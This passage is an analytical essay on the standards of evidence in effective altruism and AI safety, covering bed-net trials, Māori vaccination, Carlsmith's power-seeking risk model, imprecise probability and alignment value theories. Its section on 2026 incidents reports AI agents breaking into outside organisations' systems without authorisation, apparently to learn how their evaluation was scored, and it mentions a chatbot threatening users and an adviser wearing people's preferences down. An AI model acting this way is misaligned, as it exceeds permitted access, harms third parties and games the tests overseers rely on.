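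These failures are a reason to test whatever can be tested, but they are much weaker evidence about political campaigns, which are a different kind of activity. A donor who thinks most campaigns achieve little will rank an unmeasured one low, while a donor who thinks campaigns won the vote and the eight-hour day will rank it high. Trials of nets can't show which of these starting beliefs is better.

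By the four tests, the preference for measured results is only partly a cultural assumption. Effective altruists use it, and Crary's tradition has stated reasons for rejecting it. But GiveWell and many economists defend it in public, so it is not unargued. Replacing it would probably change the ratings of animal charities a lot. It would matter less for bed nets, which look good by almost any standard that counts children's lives.

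### Who decides what is neglected

Taillandier and colleagues combined three studies they had originally run separately. One covered tropical diseases, with 55 interviews of scientists, officials and charity workers. Another covered cultured meat, with 76 interviews and direct observation. The third traced the history of transhumanism through archives and 46 interviews, some with people in EA. The team then did further interviews in each field, including AI safety, and compared the results. Because they found some interviewees through others, their work is better evidence of how effective altruists reason than of how many reason that way.

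The tropical-disease dispute was over the word "neglected". Campaigners in the early 2000s coined the label "neglected tropical diseases" for a group of illnesses that includes leprosy, dengue and schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. These illnesses have no common biology. The campaigners wanted donors to notice diseases that got far less attention than the "big three" of HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

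In 2015 Max Dalton, who later directed the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimated what one more dollar of research funding would achieve. He grouped the big three with the rest because they were also underfunded compared with other diseases. This made sense for his question, since a donor with one more dollar has no reason to care which campaign a disease belongs to. But it removed the distinction that the specialists had created the label to make.

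Dalton had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked on these diseases. Some of the effective altruists in the study worried about this, and one asked how far a smart non-expert could get by reading. Taillandier and colleagues interpret the episode as a contest over who has the authority to set health priorities. That seems right, though the specialists' label was also a way to raise funds, and Dalton at least stated his criterion openly. But he could not tell from his calculation how a programme would go in a particular village.

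### Māori vaccination in 2021

Some effective altruists use New Zealand's response to COVID-19 to show the value of local knowledge. During the 2020 lockdown, staff at Kōkiri Marae, a Māori community centre, phoned local families and learned that many were short of food. People were avoiding food banks because they would lose *mana*, or standing, if they were seen there. The staff delivered parcels to their doors instead.

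New Zealand's government at first ran the 2021 vaccine rollout largely by itself. In October, 49% of eligible Māori had received two doses, compared with 72% of all eligible people. The government meanwhile gave more money to Māori health providers, who sent out mobile clinics and went door to door. By late December the Māori figure was 77%, according to RNZ's *Details from Waitangi Tribunal report on government's Covid-19 response*.

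The Waitangi Tribunal, a standing commission that examines Māori claims against the Crown, investigated the rollout that month. Its report, *Haumaru* (2021), supports much of this story but complicates the explanation. Older people were eligible first because vaccine was scarce. Māori are younger on average and die earlier, so officials advised Cabinet to make them eligible at a lower age, but Cabinet refused. The Tribunal concluded that if Cabinet had agreed, Māori vaccination rates would have been higher when it made its later decisions. Part of the gap therefore came from an eligibility rule, and some of it would have closed anyway once younger people became eligible.

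The Tribunal also credited Māori providers with vaccinating over 152,000 Māori between 6 October and 9 December. It described this as a 54.7% increase, twice the national increase of 27.1%. The comparison somewhat overstates the providers' success, because growth is easier from a low base. A rise from 49% to 77% is a 57% increase, while a group that starts at 72% can't grow by more than 39%. New funding and the Delta outbreak came in the same months, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from insider knowledge.

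The case is nevertheless a good reason to include insiders, though it gives little reason to oppose counting. Māori providers went to court for vaccination data so that they could find communities with low rates, Te Ao Māori News reported. The Tribunal criticised the Crown for collecting too little data on Māori, and complained that it had seen no scientific assessment of the family-based approach that Cabinet chose instead of the lower age. Insiders also disagreed with one another. A study published by the New Zealand Ministry of Health (2024) found that quarrels over vaccination had left some marae with lasting divisions.

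### Which methods AI safety researchers accept

AI safety researchers face a similar choice between measuring what is easy to count and asking the people affected. Many rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with an automatic score, or use one language model to simulate how people would react to another. *Studying People to Study AI*, a 2026 survey of 93 safety and ethics researchers, asked about collecting data directly from people instead, through interviews, surveys, experiments or fieldwork. The study also included interviews with 17 of the researchers.

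Respondents from every discipline valued such research more than they practised it. They preferred field studies to laboratory studies, but had no significant preference between numerical and qualitative work. Several interviewees, including technical ones, distrusted benchmarks because a score may not measure what it is meant to. One called scales from 0 to 100 "totally arbitrary".

The interviewees disagreed more about which studies of people count as good evidence. Several favoured "uplift" studies, which are randomised trials of how much an AI system improves what people can do. These trials have the same design as the bed-net trials, but test access to AI instead of nets. Others thought the existing uplift studies were badly designed. One technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence is easier to manipulate, while a researcher on AI's social effects replied that you can learn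 a great deal by asking ten people careful questions.

Respondents said practical obstacles held them back more than doubts about the methods did. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated lack of time at 2.6, lack of funding at 2.3, lack of participants at 1.8, and doubts about usefulness or robustness at 1.2. One interviewee lost a grant and had to drop a study that would have cost $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

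These answers suggest that human research is rare in AI safety mainly because it is slow and expensive. But the sample probably makes the field look more welcoming than it is, since people who volunteer to be interviewed about human research tend to like it. How much money and time researchers get also depends on what senior people value. Some past grant programmes asked mainly for technical work on alignment, and several junior researchers said their supervisors had discouraged them from studying people. One was fitting the work they cared about into a PhD that still looked like ordinary AI research. A student in that position would experience the field's preference for benchmarks as a shortage of funds.

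The disciplines differed more clearly when respondents rated methods for particular risks. For a serious existing risk, researchers who study AI's social effects rated human methods 0.74 points more useful than non-human ones. This preference was 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers and 0.33 points weaker for future risks. If these estimates add up, technical researchers rate human methods only about 0.09 points higher for a serious future risk such as human extinction. They have some reason to see little difference, because neither a study of users nor a benchmark can measure how likely AI is to kill everyone. A user study can show how people come to trust a system too much, and a benchmark can show how often it gives dangerous advice.

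## Estimated probabilities as evidence

Researchers cannot run a randomized trial to measure how superhuman AI would affect death rates, so people who regard AI as an existential risk rely on a different standard of evidence from the one GiveWell applies to bed nets. They argue step by step about how the future might go, assign a probability to each step, and use the result to help decide what to fund and study.

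A well-known example is the report on power-seeking AI that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2021. He split the risk of catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and gave each a credence on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, act in the world and outperform people at important tasks: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
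3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look worth using: 40%.
4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying these six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Reviewers who filled in their own numbers got anything from far below 0.001% to about 80%. Multiplying six factors can easily produce a spread like that, since a reader who gives every claim 90% gets 53%, while one who gives each 30% gets 0.07%.

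### Four informal norms

Effective altruists often justify this practice with subjective Bayesianism, the theory that a rational person has credences that obey the rules of probability and updates them by Bayes' rule. But the theory doesn't settle when someone should write a number down or how far to trust it. For these decisions, the community relies on four informal norms, which members seldom spell out.

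The first norm is to put numbers on any question worth working on, even if the numbers are invented. The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander defended "made-up statistics" in the title of a 2013 essay. Members use such calculations to see how big a problem might be and which of their guesses matters most, and few take the results literally. Researchers in other fields wait longer before using numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for instance, tells its authors to state probabilities only when they have enough evidence and agreement to support them.

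The second is that speculative reasoning is worth doing. A claim is speculative to the extent that it relies on theory rather than observation. An estimate of the number of civilisations in the galaxy is very speculative, unlike an estimate of the number of bakeries in Lyon. Most officials and scientists would drop a very speculative question before estimating a probability. Effective altruists and rationalists pursued such questions, which is how they came to discuss superhuman AI so early.

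The third norm is that credences on such questions are usually accurate enough to influence a decision. Much of the case for AI safety depends on this norm, which is the hardest of the four to defend. Someone might give a 95% chance that NATO will still exist in 2060 and a 95% chance that Germany will be a member then. Germany can't belong to an alliance that no longer exists, so these answers leave no chance that NATO survives without Germany. The person surely doesn't believe that, and can correct the numbers once someone points it out. A forecast about AI involves far more connections of this kind, and nobody can list them all.

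The fourth norm is the habit of getting off the "crazy train", and it limits the other three. When an argument leads to a conclusion that is both speculative and fanatical, members of the community suspect a mistake. A conclusion is "fanatical" if it would commit all of a community's resources to a long shot. For example, some cosmologists think the universe contains infinitely many beings, and some theories of rational choice imply that our decisions could matter to beings we can never reach. Expected value reasoning then seems to favour helping them over everything else. Most effective altruists would be glad for somebody to study this but would refuse to move the whole budget to it.

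Their refusal is sensible but hard to derive from expected value. A defender can say that long arguments usually contain an error. If each of 20 steps is 95% certain, the whole chain has only a 36% chance of being right. But this only multiplies the expected value by 0.36, and a large enough payoff makes up for any such reduction. People seem to apply the fourth norm when a conclusion strikes them as absurd, and what seems absurd changes over time. In 2005 most people would have found both an AI takeover and the infinite aliens absurd.

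### What betting arguments establish

The usual defence of numerical credences is a betting argument. Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also a credence of 0.6 that it won't. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. She spends $1.20 and collects exactly $1 whatever the weather. The general argument runs as follows:

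1. A person's credence in a claim fixes a single price at which they would either buy or sell a $1 bet on it.
2. If these prices break the rules of probability, somebody who knows no more than they do can offer them a set of bets that is certain to lose them money.
3. It is irrational to accept a certain loss.
4. A rational person's credences therefore obey the rules of probability.

Given the first premise, mathematicians can prove the second, and few people would dispute the third. But the conclusion only requires credences to be coherent, meaning that they fit together. Ana's credences are coherent if she assigns 0.6 to rain and 0.4 to no rain, or 0.99 and 0.01. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 80% and someone who puts it at 0.001% can both be coherent. We can choose between their estimates only on the basis of evidence, and the argument doesn't show how to interpret limited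 evidence.

The first premise is also open to doubt. Consider a bet that pays $1 if there is an AI catastrophe. A cautious person might buy it for 1 cent, sell it for 30 cents, and decline to trade at any price in between. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from her. The argument therefore yields exact credences only because it assumes that each person has a single price at which they would either buy or sell.

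### Ranges instead of single numbers

Philosophers who side with the cautious person defend imprecise probability, the view that a rational credence can be a range. The range should be narrow where the evidence is good, as with a coin tossed 10,000 times, and wide where there is little evidence.

The probability estimate a donor uses can change what they should do. Suppose a donor has $5 million. At $5,000 per death averted, bed nets would avert 1,000 deaths. An AI safety project might slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive, but the donor can only say that the reduction is between one in a billion and one in a million. The project's expected value is then between 8 and 8,000 deaths averted, which is far worse than the nets at the low end and better at the high end.

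A donor who insists on a single number has to choose one from the range. The ordinary midpoint is about 4,000 deaths averted, which favours the project. The same evidence gives a geometric midpoint of about 250, which favours the nets, and this midpoint is at least as natural when estimates differ by factors of ten. A donor who keeps the range can adopt a cautious rule, such as picking the option with the better worst case, which favours the nets, or she can accept that the evidence permits either choice.

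Imprecise probability has its own difficulties, since the ends of a range may be as hard to justify as a single number. The philosopher Adam Elga also describes two bets on the same claim, offered one after the other. The first costs $10 if the claim is true and pays $15 if it is false. The second pays $15 if the claim is true and costs $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, yet a person whose credence in the claim runs from 0.1 to 0.8 could turn down both. Defenders answer that she knows both bets are coming and should plan for them together.

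A grant-maker who accepts a range of probabilities rather than a single estimate still has to decide how to spend the money. But she can see when the evidence no longer settles that decision, and can ask what else she is basing it on.

### The charge of made-up numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the objection more bluntly. They call the idea of estimating such a probability "not meaningful" because no past data exist to calibrate it (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). Part of the worry is that a reader who sees "5%" may mistake the product of six guesses for a measurement.

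Defenders of numerical estimates reply that people who use vague words are making the same guesses without stating them. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to write the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, though they had all agreed to the same sentence without noticing the disagreement. Carlsmith's readers can at least see where they disagree with him, since someone who finds 40% too high for the third claim can argue about that claim alone.

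Forecasts stated as numbers can also be scored for accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while one who says 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used scores like these to show that some people consistently forecast world events better than others, and that practice helps.

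The reply is strong for questions that resolve within a year or so, but Carlsmith's claims run to 2070, and Tetlock himself found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Readers can dispute Carlsmith's estimate but cannot yet score it against outcomes, so the defence only partly applies.

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not act on speculative estimates of AI risk, but this advice is good only if the risk is small or distant enough to leave time to respond. Their advice therefore still relies on an estimate, which is hard to criticise if it is left unstated.

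The third norm is the most likely of these to be a cultural assumption, judged by the four tests. It holds that credences are accurate enough to act on even when evidence is very thin. Effective altruists rely on it whenever they rank AI against malaria. Philosophers have argued at length that credences should be coherent, but effective altruists much more rarely argue that their own are accurate. Climate scientists and defenders of imprecise probability have given reasons for rejecting the norm. The example of the donor with $5 million shows that replacing it can change the decision, at least when a grant's benefit is that uncertain.

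### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Holden Karnofsky has held both standards of evidence in turn and has described the change in detail. He first heard the argument about AI in 2007, the year GiveWell began. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls finding the idea fascinating but feeling unqualified to judge it. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it, and he assumed that experts had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to state.

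In 2011 he told Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute that he would not recommend it to donors. A year later, in a long post on LessWrong, Karnofsky set out three main objections:

- Even if 100 of the world's most able people had checked the goals of a superhuman AI, he thought switching it on would probably end in disaster. Complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, in which people try something, see how it goes and adjust.
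- He expected advanced AI to be a tool rather than an agent. Google Maps calculates a route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to follow it. An agent would carry out the plan itself.
- He thought the future would probably turn out so differently that the institute's theory of "Friendly" AI would be irrelevant.

He also rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, and pointed out that the institute's leading figures rejected it too.

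Karnofsky put the probability of disaster in the first objection and the probability of irrelevance in the third at over 90% each, with no data for either. At the time he ran an organisation famous for demanding measured results, so his post is good evidence that sceptics also estimate probabilities once they have to decide.

His view began to change in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues mostly had no interest in the danger or feared looking unserious if they discussed it, but didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or criticize it. Instead, it was widely praised, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that the problem was real. None of the researchers whose criticisms Karnofsky saw used his argument about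 tools and agents. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 gave him the same impression. He was also learning about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, and came to think agents might be easier to build than he had supposed.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) concluded that no established field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on these risks. He had previously been reassured by the silence of experts, but the experts he had in mind did not exist.

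This was a reasonable correction. If researchers keep quiet for the sake of their careers, they will keep quiet whether or not the danger is real, so their silence is no evidence either way. An interview by Taillandier and colleagues supports this reading, with a computer science professor saying that if he worked on AI safety, he would stop getting funding and could support fewer students.

However, a lack of experts also means that few people could have caught a mistake. Karnofsky partly compensated by giving more weight to arguments that interested effective altruists. One reason he gave was that they had noticed AI early, but this counts in their favour only if AI is as dangerous as he had come to believe. He acknowledged that the changes in his views had driven one another, and said he wasn't certain they were correct.

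Taillandier and colleagues describe the funder's reasoning about AI as a kind of entrepreneurial intuition, which slightly understates the process, since Karnofsky predicted how *Superintelligence* would be received and changed his mind when the prediction failed. But that prediction was about AI researchers' opinions, and no comparable test was available for the danger itself. Other staff at Open Philanthropy noted that no one could reliably predict breakthroughs by surveying experts or extrapolating from current progress. The funder went on to give $14 million between 2016 and 2023 to MIRI, the institute Karnofsky had turned down under its earlier name.

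Values also influenced whether people accepted the arguments for AI safety. A graduate student told the interviewers that these arguments had seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He came to accept them after thinking about population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that asks how much future people's lives count. His view of what was at stake had apparently changed more than his view of the technology.

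### A high bar for evidence is also a choice

Governments face a version of Karnofsky's problem. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a paper by seventeen researchers, asked for a high standard of evidence before policymakers make major commitments.

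Casper and colleagues object that a high bar for evidence isn't neutral, because the existing evidence is a skewed sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, so they catch a language model's openly prejudiced statements more readily than its subtler associations. And some disasters have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful flights before it broke up in 1986.

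A little algebra shows why any bar involves a value judgement. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, L the cost of failing to act if it is, and C the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting has the lower expected cost when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

A regulator who demands 95% certainty of a danger before making a rule acts as if a needless rule were 19 times worse than a missed danger. That may be right for some rules, but it would be very strange for a requirement to register a large model with the government.

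Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers do their work, mostly by making them document and report things. Weak evidence is a reason to adopt these rules, because they produce evidence. The paper lists 15 such measures, including incident reports, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By the paper's count, the UK had adopted only one of them as of February 2025, a government AI institute.

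A regulator can support most of this list without any view on whether the risk of extinction is 5% or 0.001%. The proposal therefore suits people who think an honest probability estimate is a wide range. The paper is weaker on history. It describes how tobacco and oil companies called for more research to delay regulation, and it criticizes five of the 17 researchers for having undisclosed ties to industry. Those ties are a good reason to discount the researchers' authority, but they don't show that the argument is wrong.

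The warnings in the tobacco and oil examples were also all correct. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and similar fears helped to justify India's forced sterilisations in the middle of that decade. A census would have been a much better response, which fits the distinction between process and substance. But the sterilisations also show how much harm a government can do when it acts on a confident forecast.

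### Forecasts and results since 2025

Some forecasts about AI can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-range questions. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard. The two groups' Brier scores on this question were about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

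Forecasters have also overestimated how fast AI would progress. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps nearly all of it within a year. Anthropic reported in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged that May, so the forecast was too fast even for Amodei's own company.

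On balance, the record favours the people who took rapid progress seriously and counts against the idea that speculation about AI is worthless. It is also a reason for caution about the third norm, because people with excellent track records in other areas were confidently wrong about AI.

The results are much less informative about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. The superforecasters were further off than the experts on the olympiad, which gives them some reason to raise their extinction estimate, but doesn't show by how much. Capability results bear mainly on the first of Carlsmith's six claims. If he became certain of that claim and changed nothing else, his 5% estimate would rise only to about 8%. Most of his remaining doubt is about whether capable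 systems will seek power and whether people will be able to stop them.

### The incidents of 2026

Some evidence on those questions also emerged in 2026. On several occasions, AI agents that companies were testing or training got into outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed such cases. In one, the victim announced the attack before the developer had traced it to its own agents. METR, which tests AI systems, investigated that case and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation was scored.

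The incidents show that AI agents can pursue a goal by means nobody authorised, and that leading companies can fail to contain them. They also count against Karnofsky's old expectation that AI would remain a tool that advises people and leaves them to act. Since 2026, critics can no longer call unauthorised action by AI agents pure speculation.

But Carlsmith's fourth claim requires more than a trillion dollars of damage. The incidents caused far less, and people were able to investigate and respond. The best-documented attack grew out of a cybersecurity evaluation, where breaking into computers was close to the assigned task. Anthropic's cases happened during misconfigured evaluations, so human error partly explains them. An agent that tries to find out how a test is scored may not be seeking power beyond the test.

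Bayes' rule shows how much depends on judgement here. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 5% that humanity will eventually lose control of AI. She thinks incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if humanity will lose control, and a 60% chance if it won't, because hurried companies make mistakes in either case. Her credence should rise to about 7%. If she puts the second figure at 10% instead, it should rise to about 32%. She can't get that figure from a trial. Companies could narrow the dispute by publishing how many comparable runs ended without a breach, which a list of incidents leaves out.

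## Good outcomes as welfare and satisfied preferences

Expected value calculations need a number for how good each outcome would be. Effective altruists usually base that number on welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. AI alignment researchers more often base it on preferences, meaning what people would choose.

An invented case illustrates the assumptions behind these habits. A company wants to mine copper under a forest. The 400 people who live there regard the forest as kin. Their ancestors are buried in it, and they owe it care as they would a grandparent. The company offers each of them $20,000 and a house beside a similar forest 50 kilometres away. In the nearest town, 2,000 people would gain from the mine. The regional government has to decide whether to allow it, and an official asks an AI adviser what to recommend.

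Suppose the adviser estimates that the mine is worth 10 units of welfare to each townsperson, and that each villager loses 40 units even after compensation. The gains come to 20,000 and the losses to 16,000, so the adviser recommends the mine. That answer relies on four claims:

- Value lies in states of the world, so the right choice is the one with the best results. Philosophers call this consequentialism.
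- A state of the world is good or bad because of how individual lives go in it.
- Every gain and loss fits on one scale, and the adviser can add them up. Philosophers call this aggregation.
- People's preferences, stated or shown by their choices, reveal what is good for them.

A person can accept some of these and reject others. The philosopher G. E. Moore was a consequentialist who thought beauty had value even if nobody saw it, so he could have counted the forest itself as valuable.

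Consequentialism is unusually popular in effective altruism. About 80% of respondents to the 2019 EA Survey leaned towards it, compared with about 31% of academic philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Most of those philosophers work in Western countries, so calling consequentialism a "Western" assumption is too broad.

### Duties that good results don't cancel

Immanuel Kant argued in the eighteenth century that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve, because they treat a person merely as a means. Suppose the company gets the villagers' signatures by hiding a report that the mine will poison their river. A consequentialist adviser objects because of the harm the deception will probably do. A Kantian adviser says that the villagers haven't consented, because they were deceived, so the government has no agreement to approve.

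The consequentialist can answer that being deceived is itself a bad outcome and should be counted. This brings the consequentialist closer to Kant, but they still disagree about some cases. If one lie by the official would prevent five lies by the company, telling it gives the better outcome, but Kant forbids it.

Kantians disagree about how strict to be. Kant wrote that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding, and many of his modern followers think he was wrong. He also held that persons have dignity rather than a price, so nothing can replace them. But he attributed dignity only to rational beings. Christine Korsgaard has extended Kantian duties to animals, though not to trees. A Kantian adviser can therefore defend the villagers' right to refuse, but can't easily say that the mine would wrong the forest.

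### Goods that belong to a community

Ubuntu is a family of southern African ideas often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other people. Schmer-Galunder (2026) writes in *Culture in the Code* that in Ubuntu philosophy, rights and responsibilities come from people's dependence on one another rather than from each person separately.

Suppose the company scattered the 400 villagers across 40 towns, and each became healthier and richer. Total individual welfare would rise, but the community would no longer exist. An adviser who follows Ubuntu can report this as a loss even though it isn't reflected in any villager's individual welfare.

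African philosophers disagree about how far to take this. Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that people become persons gradually, by taking their place in a community. Kwame Gyekye replied that this leaves too little room for individual rights. Others disagree about the forest. Thaddeus Metz, who has developed Ubuntu into a general theory of right action, centres his theory on relationships that people can take part in. Mogobe Ramose extends Ubuntu to ancestors and the natural world, which is much closer to what the villagers believe.

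The individualist's best reply is that communities can silence their own members. If 150 of the 400 villagers would rather take the money, an adviser who speaks only of the community's good hides their disagreement. Gyekye's version would give the adviser a reason to mention that disagreement.

### Adding up gains and losses

The philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont developed Confucian role ethics, a reading of early Chinese thought in which a person is made up of roles such as daughter, neighbour and official, each with its own obligations. On this reading, no individual exists apart from these roles, so an analyst can't isolate a person's welfare and add it to everyone else's. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that an upright son covers up for a father who has stolen a sheep. The son doesn't weigh his father against the sheep's owner as one person against another.

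A Confucian adviser would ask what a good official owes to families whose ancestors are buried in the forest. Part of the answer might be *li*, the rites and courtesies through which people express respect. If villagers honour their dead by tending the graves, moving the graves for a fee damages that practice, and the fee can't restore it.

Other scholars, such as Philip Ivanhoe, read the Confucians mainly as theorists of good character, and think a person can step back from a role and judge it. Early China also had consequentialists, so adding up benefits is neither a modern nor an exclusively Western idea. The followers of Mozi judged policies by whether they increased wealth, population and order, and wanted people to care about everyone impartially. The Confucian Mencius attacked them for it.

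A separate objection is that some goods can't be measured on a common scale. Schmer-Galunder argues that where obligations, memories and kinship tie people to a place, another territory can't substitute for it, just as a stranger with the same social function can't replace a friend. The company assumes that such a substitution is possible when it offers a similar forest.

Schmer-Galunder's example of German forestry is less convincing on this point. From the eighteenth century, foresters valued trees as timber and planted them in rows. Yields rose at first, but without undergrowth the soil declined and the trees became more vulnerable to storms and disease. This shows that the foresters measured too little. A consequentialist could agree and add soil, insects and water to the calculation.

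The strongest formal argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain how alignment researchers use it:

1. Each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so a utility function U_i can represent them.
2. The AI system's preferences obey the same axioms.
3. Everyone agrees about the probabilities.
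4. If every person prefers one option to another, so does the AI system.

It follows that the system's utility function is a weighted sum:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights. He thought that someone choosing without knowing which of these people they would be should assign the same probability to being each of them.

The theorem doesn't specify how the adviser should compare a villager's units with a townsperson's. An analyst supplied the 10 and the 40, and the recommendation would reverse at 51 units per villager.

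The requirement that everyone's preferences obey the axioms is also open to challenge. Suppose a villager can't say whether the forest or the company's offer is better. If she were indifferent, adding $100 to the offer should make her prefer it. If she still can't rank them, her preferences have a gap, and no utility function represents them exactly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to experiments in which people's preferences have such gaps.

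A defender of aggregation can answer that whoever decides has ranked the options anyway, as GiveWell argues about its moral weights. But the official can choose without judging one option better, for example by letting the villagers decide, so she needs a way to decide but not necessarily a ranking.

### What preferences reveal

Care ethics grew out of work by American feminists in the 1980s, including the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings. It starts from the fact that everyone depends on others for part of their life. Carers learn what someone needs by paying attention to that person, and this may differ from what the person asks for. An adviser in this tradition would ask who looks after the villagers' old people and whether that help would survive the move, even if the villagers had already signed the company's form.

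Noddings at first tied the duty to care closely to personal encounters, so an official who never visits the forest would have little duty to care. Joan Tronto answered that care is also a public responsibility, and with Berenice Fisher she defined it broadly enough to include maintaining the environment. Both versions risk paternalism, since a carer who looks past what people say may override them. Preference theories are popular partly because they guard against this.

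They do so imperfectly, because people adapt their preferences to what they can get. Twenty years after the move, the villagers' children might prefer the town. A system that aims to satisfy preferences would then count the relocation as a success, even if the company had spent those years teaching the children to be ashamed of the forest.

An AI system can cause such a change itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so a system can satisfy those preferences either by respecting people or by shaping what they want. For example, support for the move might rise from 20% to 60% after the adviser talks with the villagers every day for a year. The villagers could reach the same final preference because they learned something true about the offer or because the adviser wore them down.

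Alignment researchers also need a way to get from choices to preferences. A common model, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people usually choose what they value more but sometimes make mistakes:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that someone makes choice c, E[U(c)] is the expected utility of that choice, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If a villager picks the forest over the money in 90% of surveys, then β times the difference in utility is ln 9, or about 2.2. If she refuses every time, whatever the sum, the estimated difference grows without limit. The model therefore can't distinguish someone who thinks it wrong to sell a relative from someone holding out for an enormous price.

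### Zhi-Xuan and Shah on whether AI needs a theory of the good

Tan Zhi-Xuan, the lead author of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, had made a broader complaint in 2020 while a doctoral student at MIT. In a talk to effective altruists, Zhi-Xuan argued that alignment researchers draw on a small corner of philosophy, and named five tendencies:

1. Connectionism is the view that knowledge is best stored in the weights of neural networks, rather than in language-like symbols.
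2. Behaviourism here means treating people and machines as learners from large amounts of experience, rather than as reasoners who plan with a model of the world.
3. A Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, says that desires or rewards move people. It leaves little room for commitments and moral principles.
4. Decision-theoretic rationality means maximising expected value and updating by Bayes' rule. It leaves out much of what philosophers have said about argument, and about what is worth wanting in the first place.
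5. Consequentialism locates value in outcomes.

Zhi-Xuan thought the success of deep learning had encouraged the first three, while decision theory and consequentialism came largely from economics, computer science and communities such as effective altruism. Researchers might therefore overlook useful ideas from elsewhere. Zhi-Xuan grew up finding much Confucian thought oppressive, but came to value its idea that people learn what to care about from shared norms. If that is right, an adviser should learn the practices that taught the villagers to see the forest as kin before polling them one by one.

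Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who then ran a newsletter about the field, accepted part of this. He agreed that the field would be parochial, and would benefit from more philosophies, if its aim were to define the good and have an AI system maximise it. He also agreed that researchers lean towards consequentialism, but doubted that their methods require it. A designer can write a reward function that penalises lying whatever the lie achieves.

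Shah's main reply was that alignment researchers need a general method for building systems that carry out a specific task in the way people meant it, which doesn't require anyone to define the good. He said markets, governments and public pressure would then settle how people use the systems, as they do with other technologies. He added that most alignment researchers might not share his view.

Zhi-Xuan answered that a system can't interpret a task as intended without common sense, and that common sense includes social and moral judgement. Suppose the company asks the adviser to draft a relocation plan. Common sense tells the adviser not to forge signatures, but it is less clear whether the plan has to mention the graves. A villager would find it indecent to leave them out, while an engineer might think they belong in an appendix. Zhi-Xuan also pointed out that people already used AI in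 law and as personal assistants, where the limits of a task are unclear.

Shah's response was compatible with common sense containing values. He said that children learn common sense without any theory of ethics, and that a machine should be able to learn it from its widespread effects on what people do. Another participant objected that children learn right from wrong in the same way. Shah agreed, but said that a child's grasp of right and wrong isn't good enough to maximise. A system that maximises a definition of the good needs that definition to be almost exactly correct, while a system that does a limited task sensibly can be somewhat wrong without disaster.

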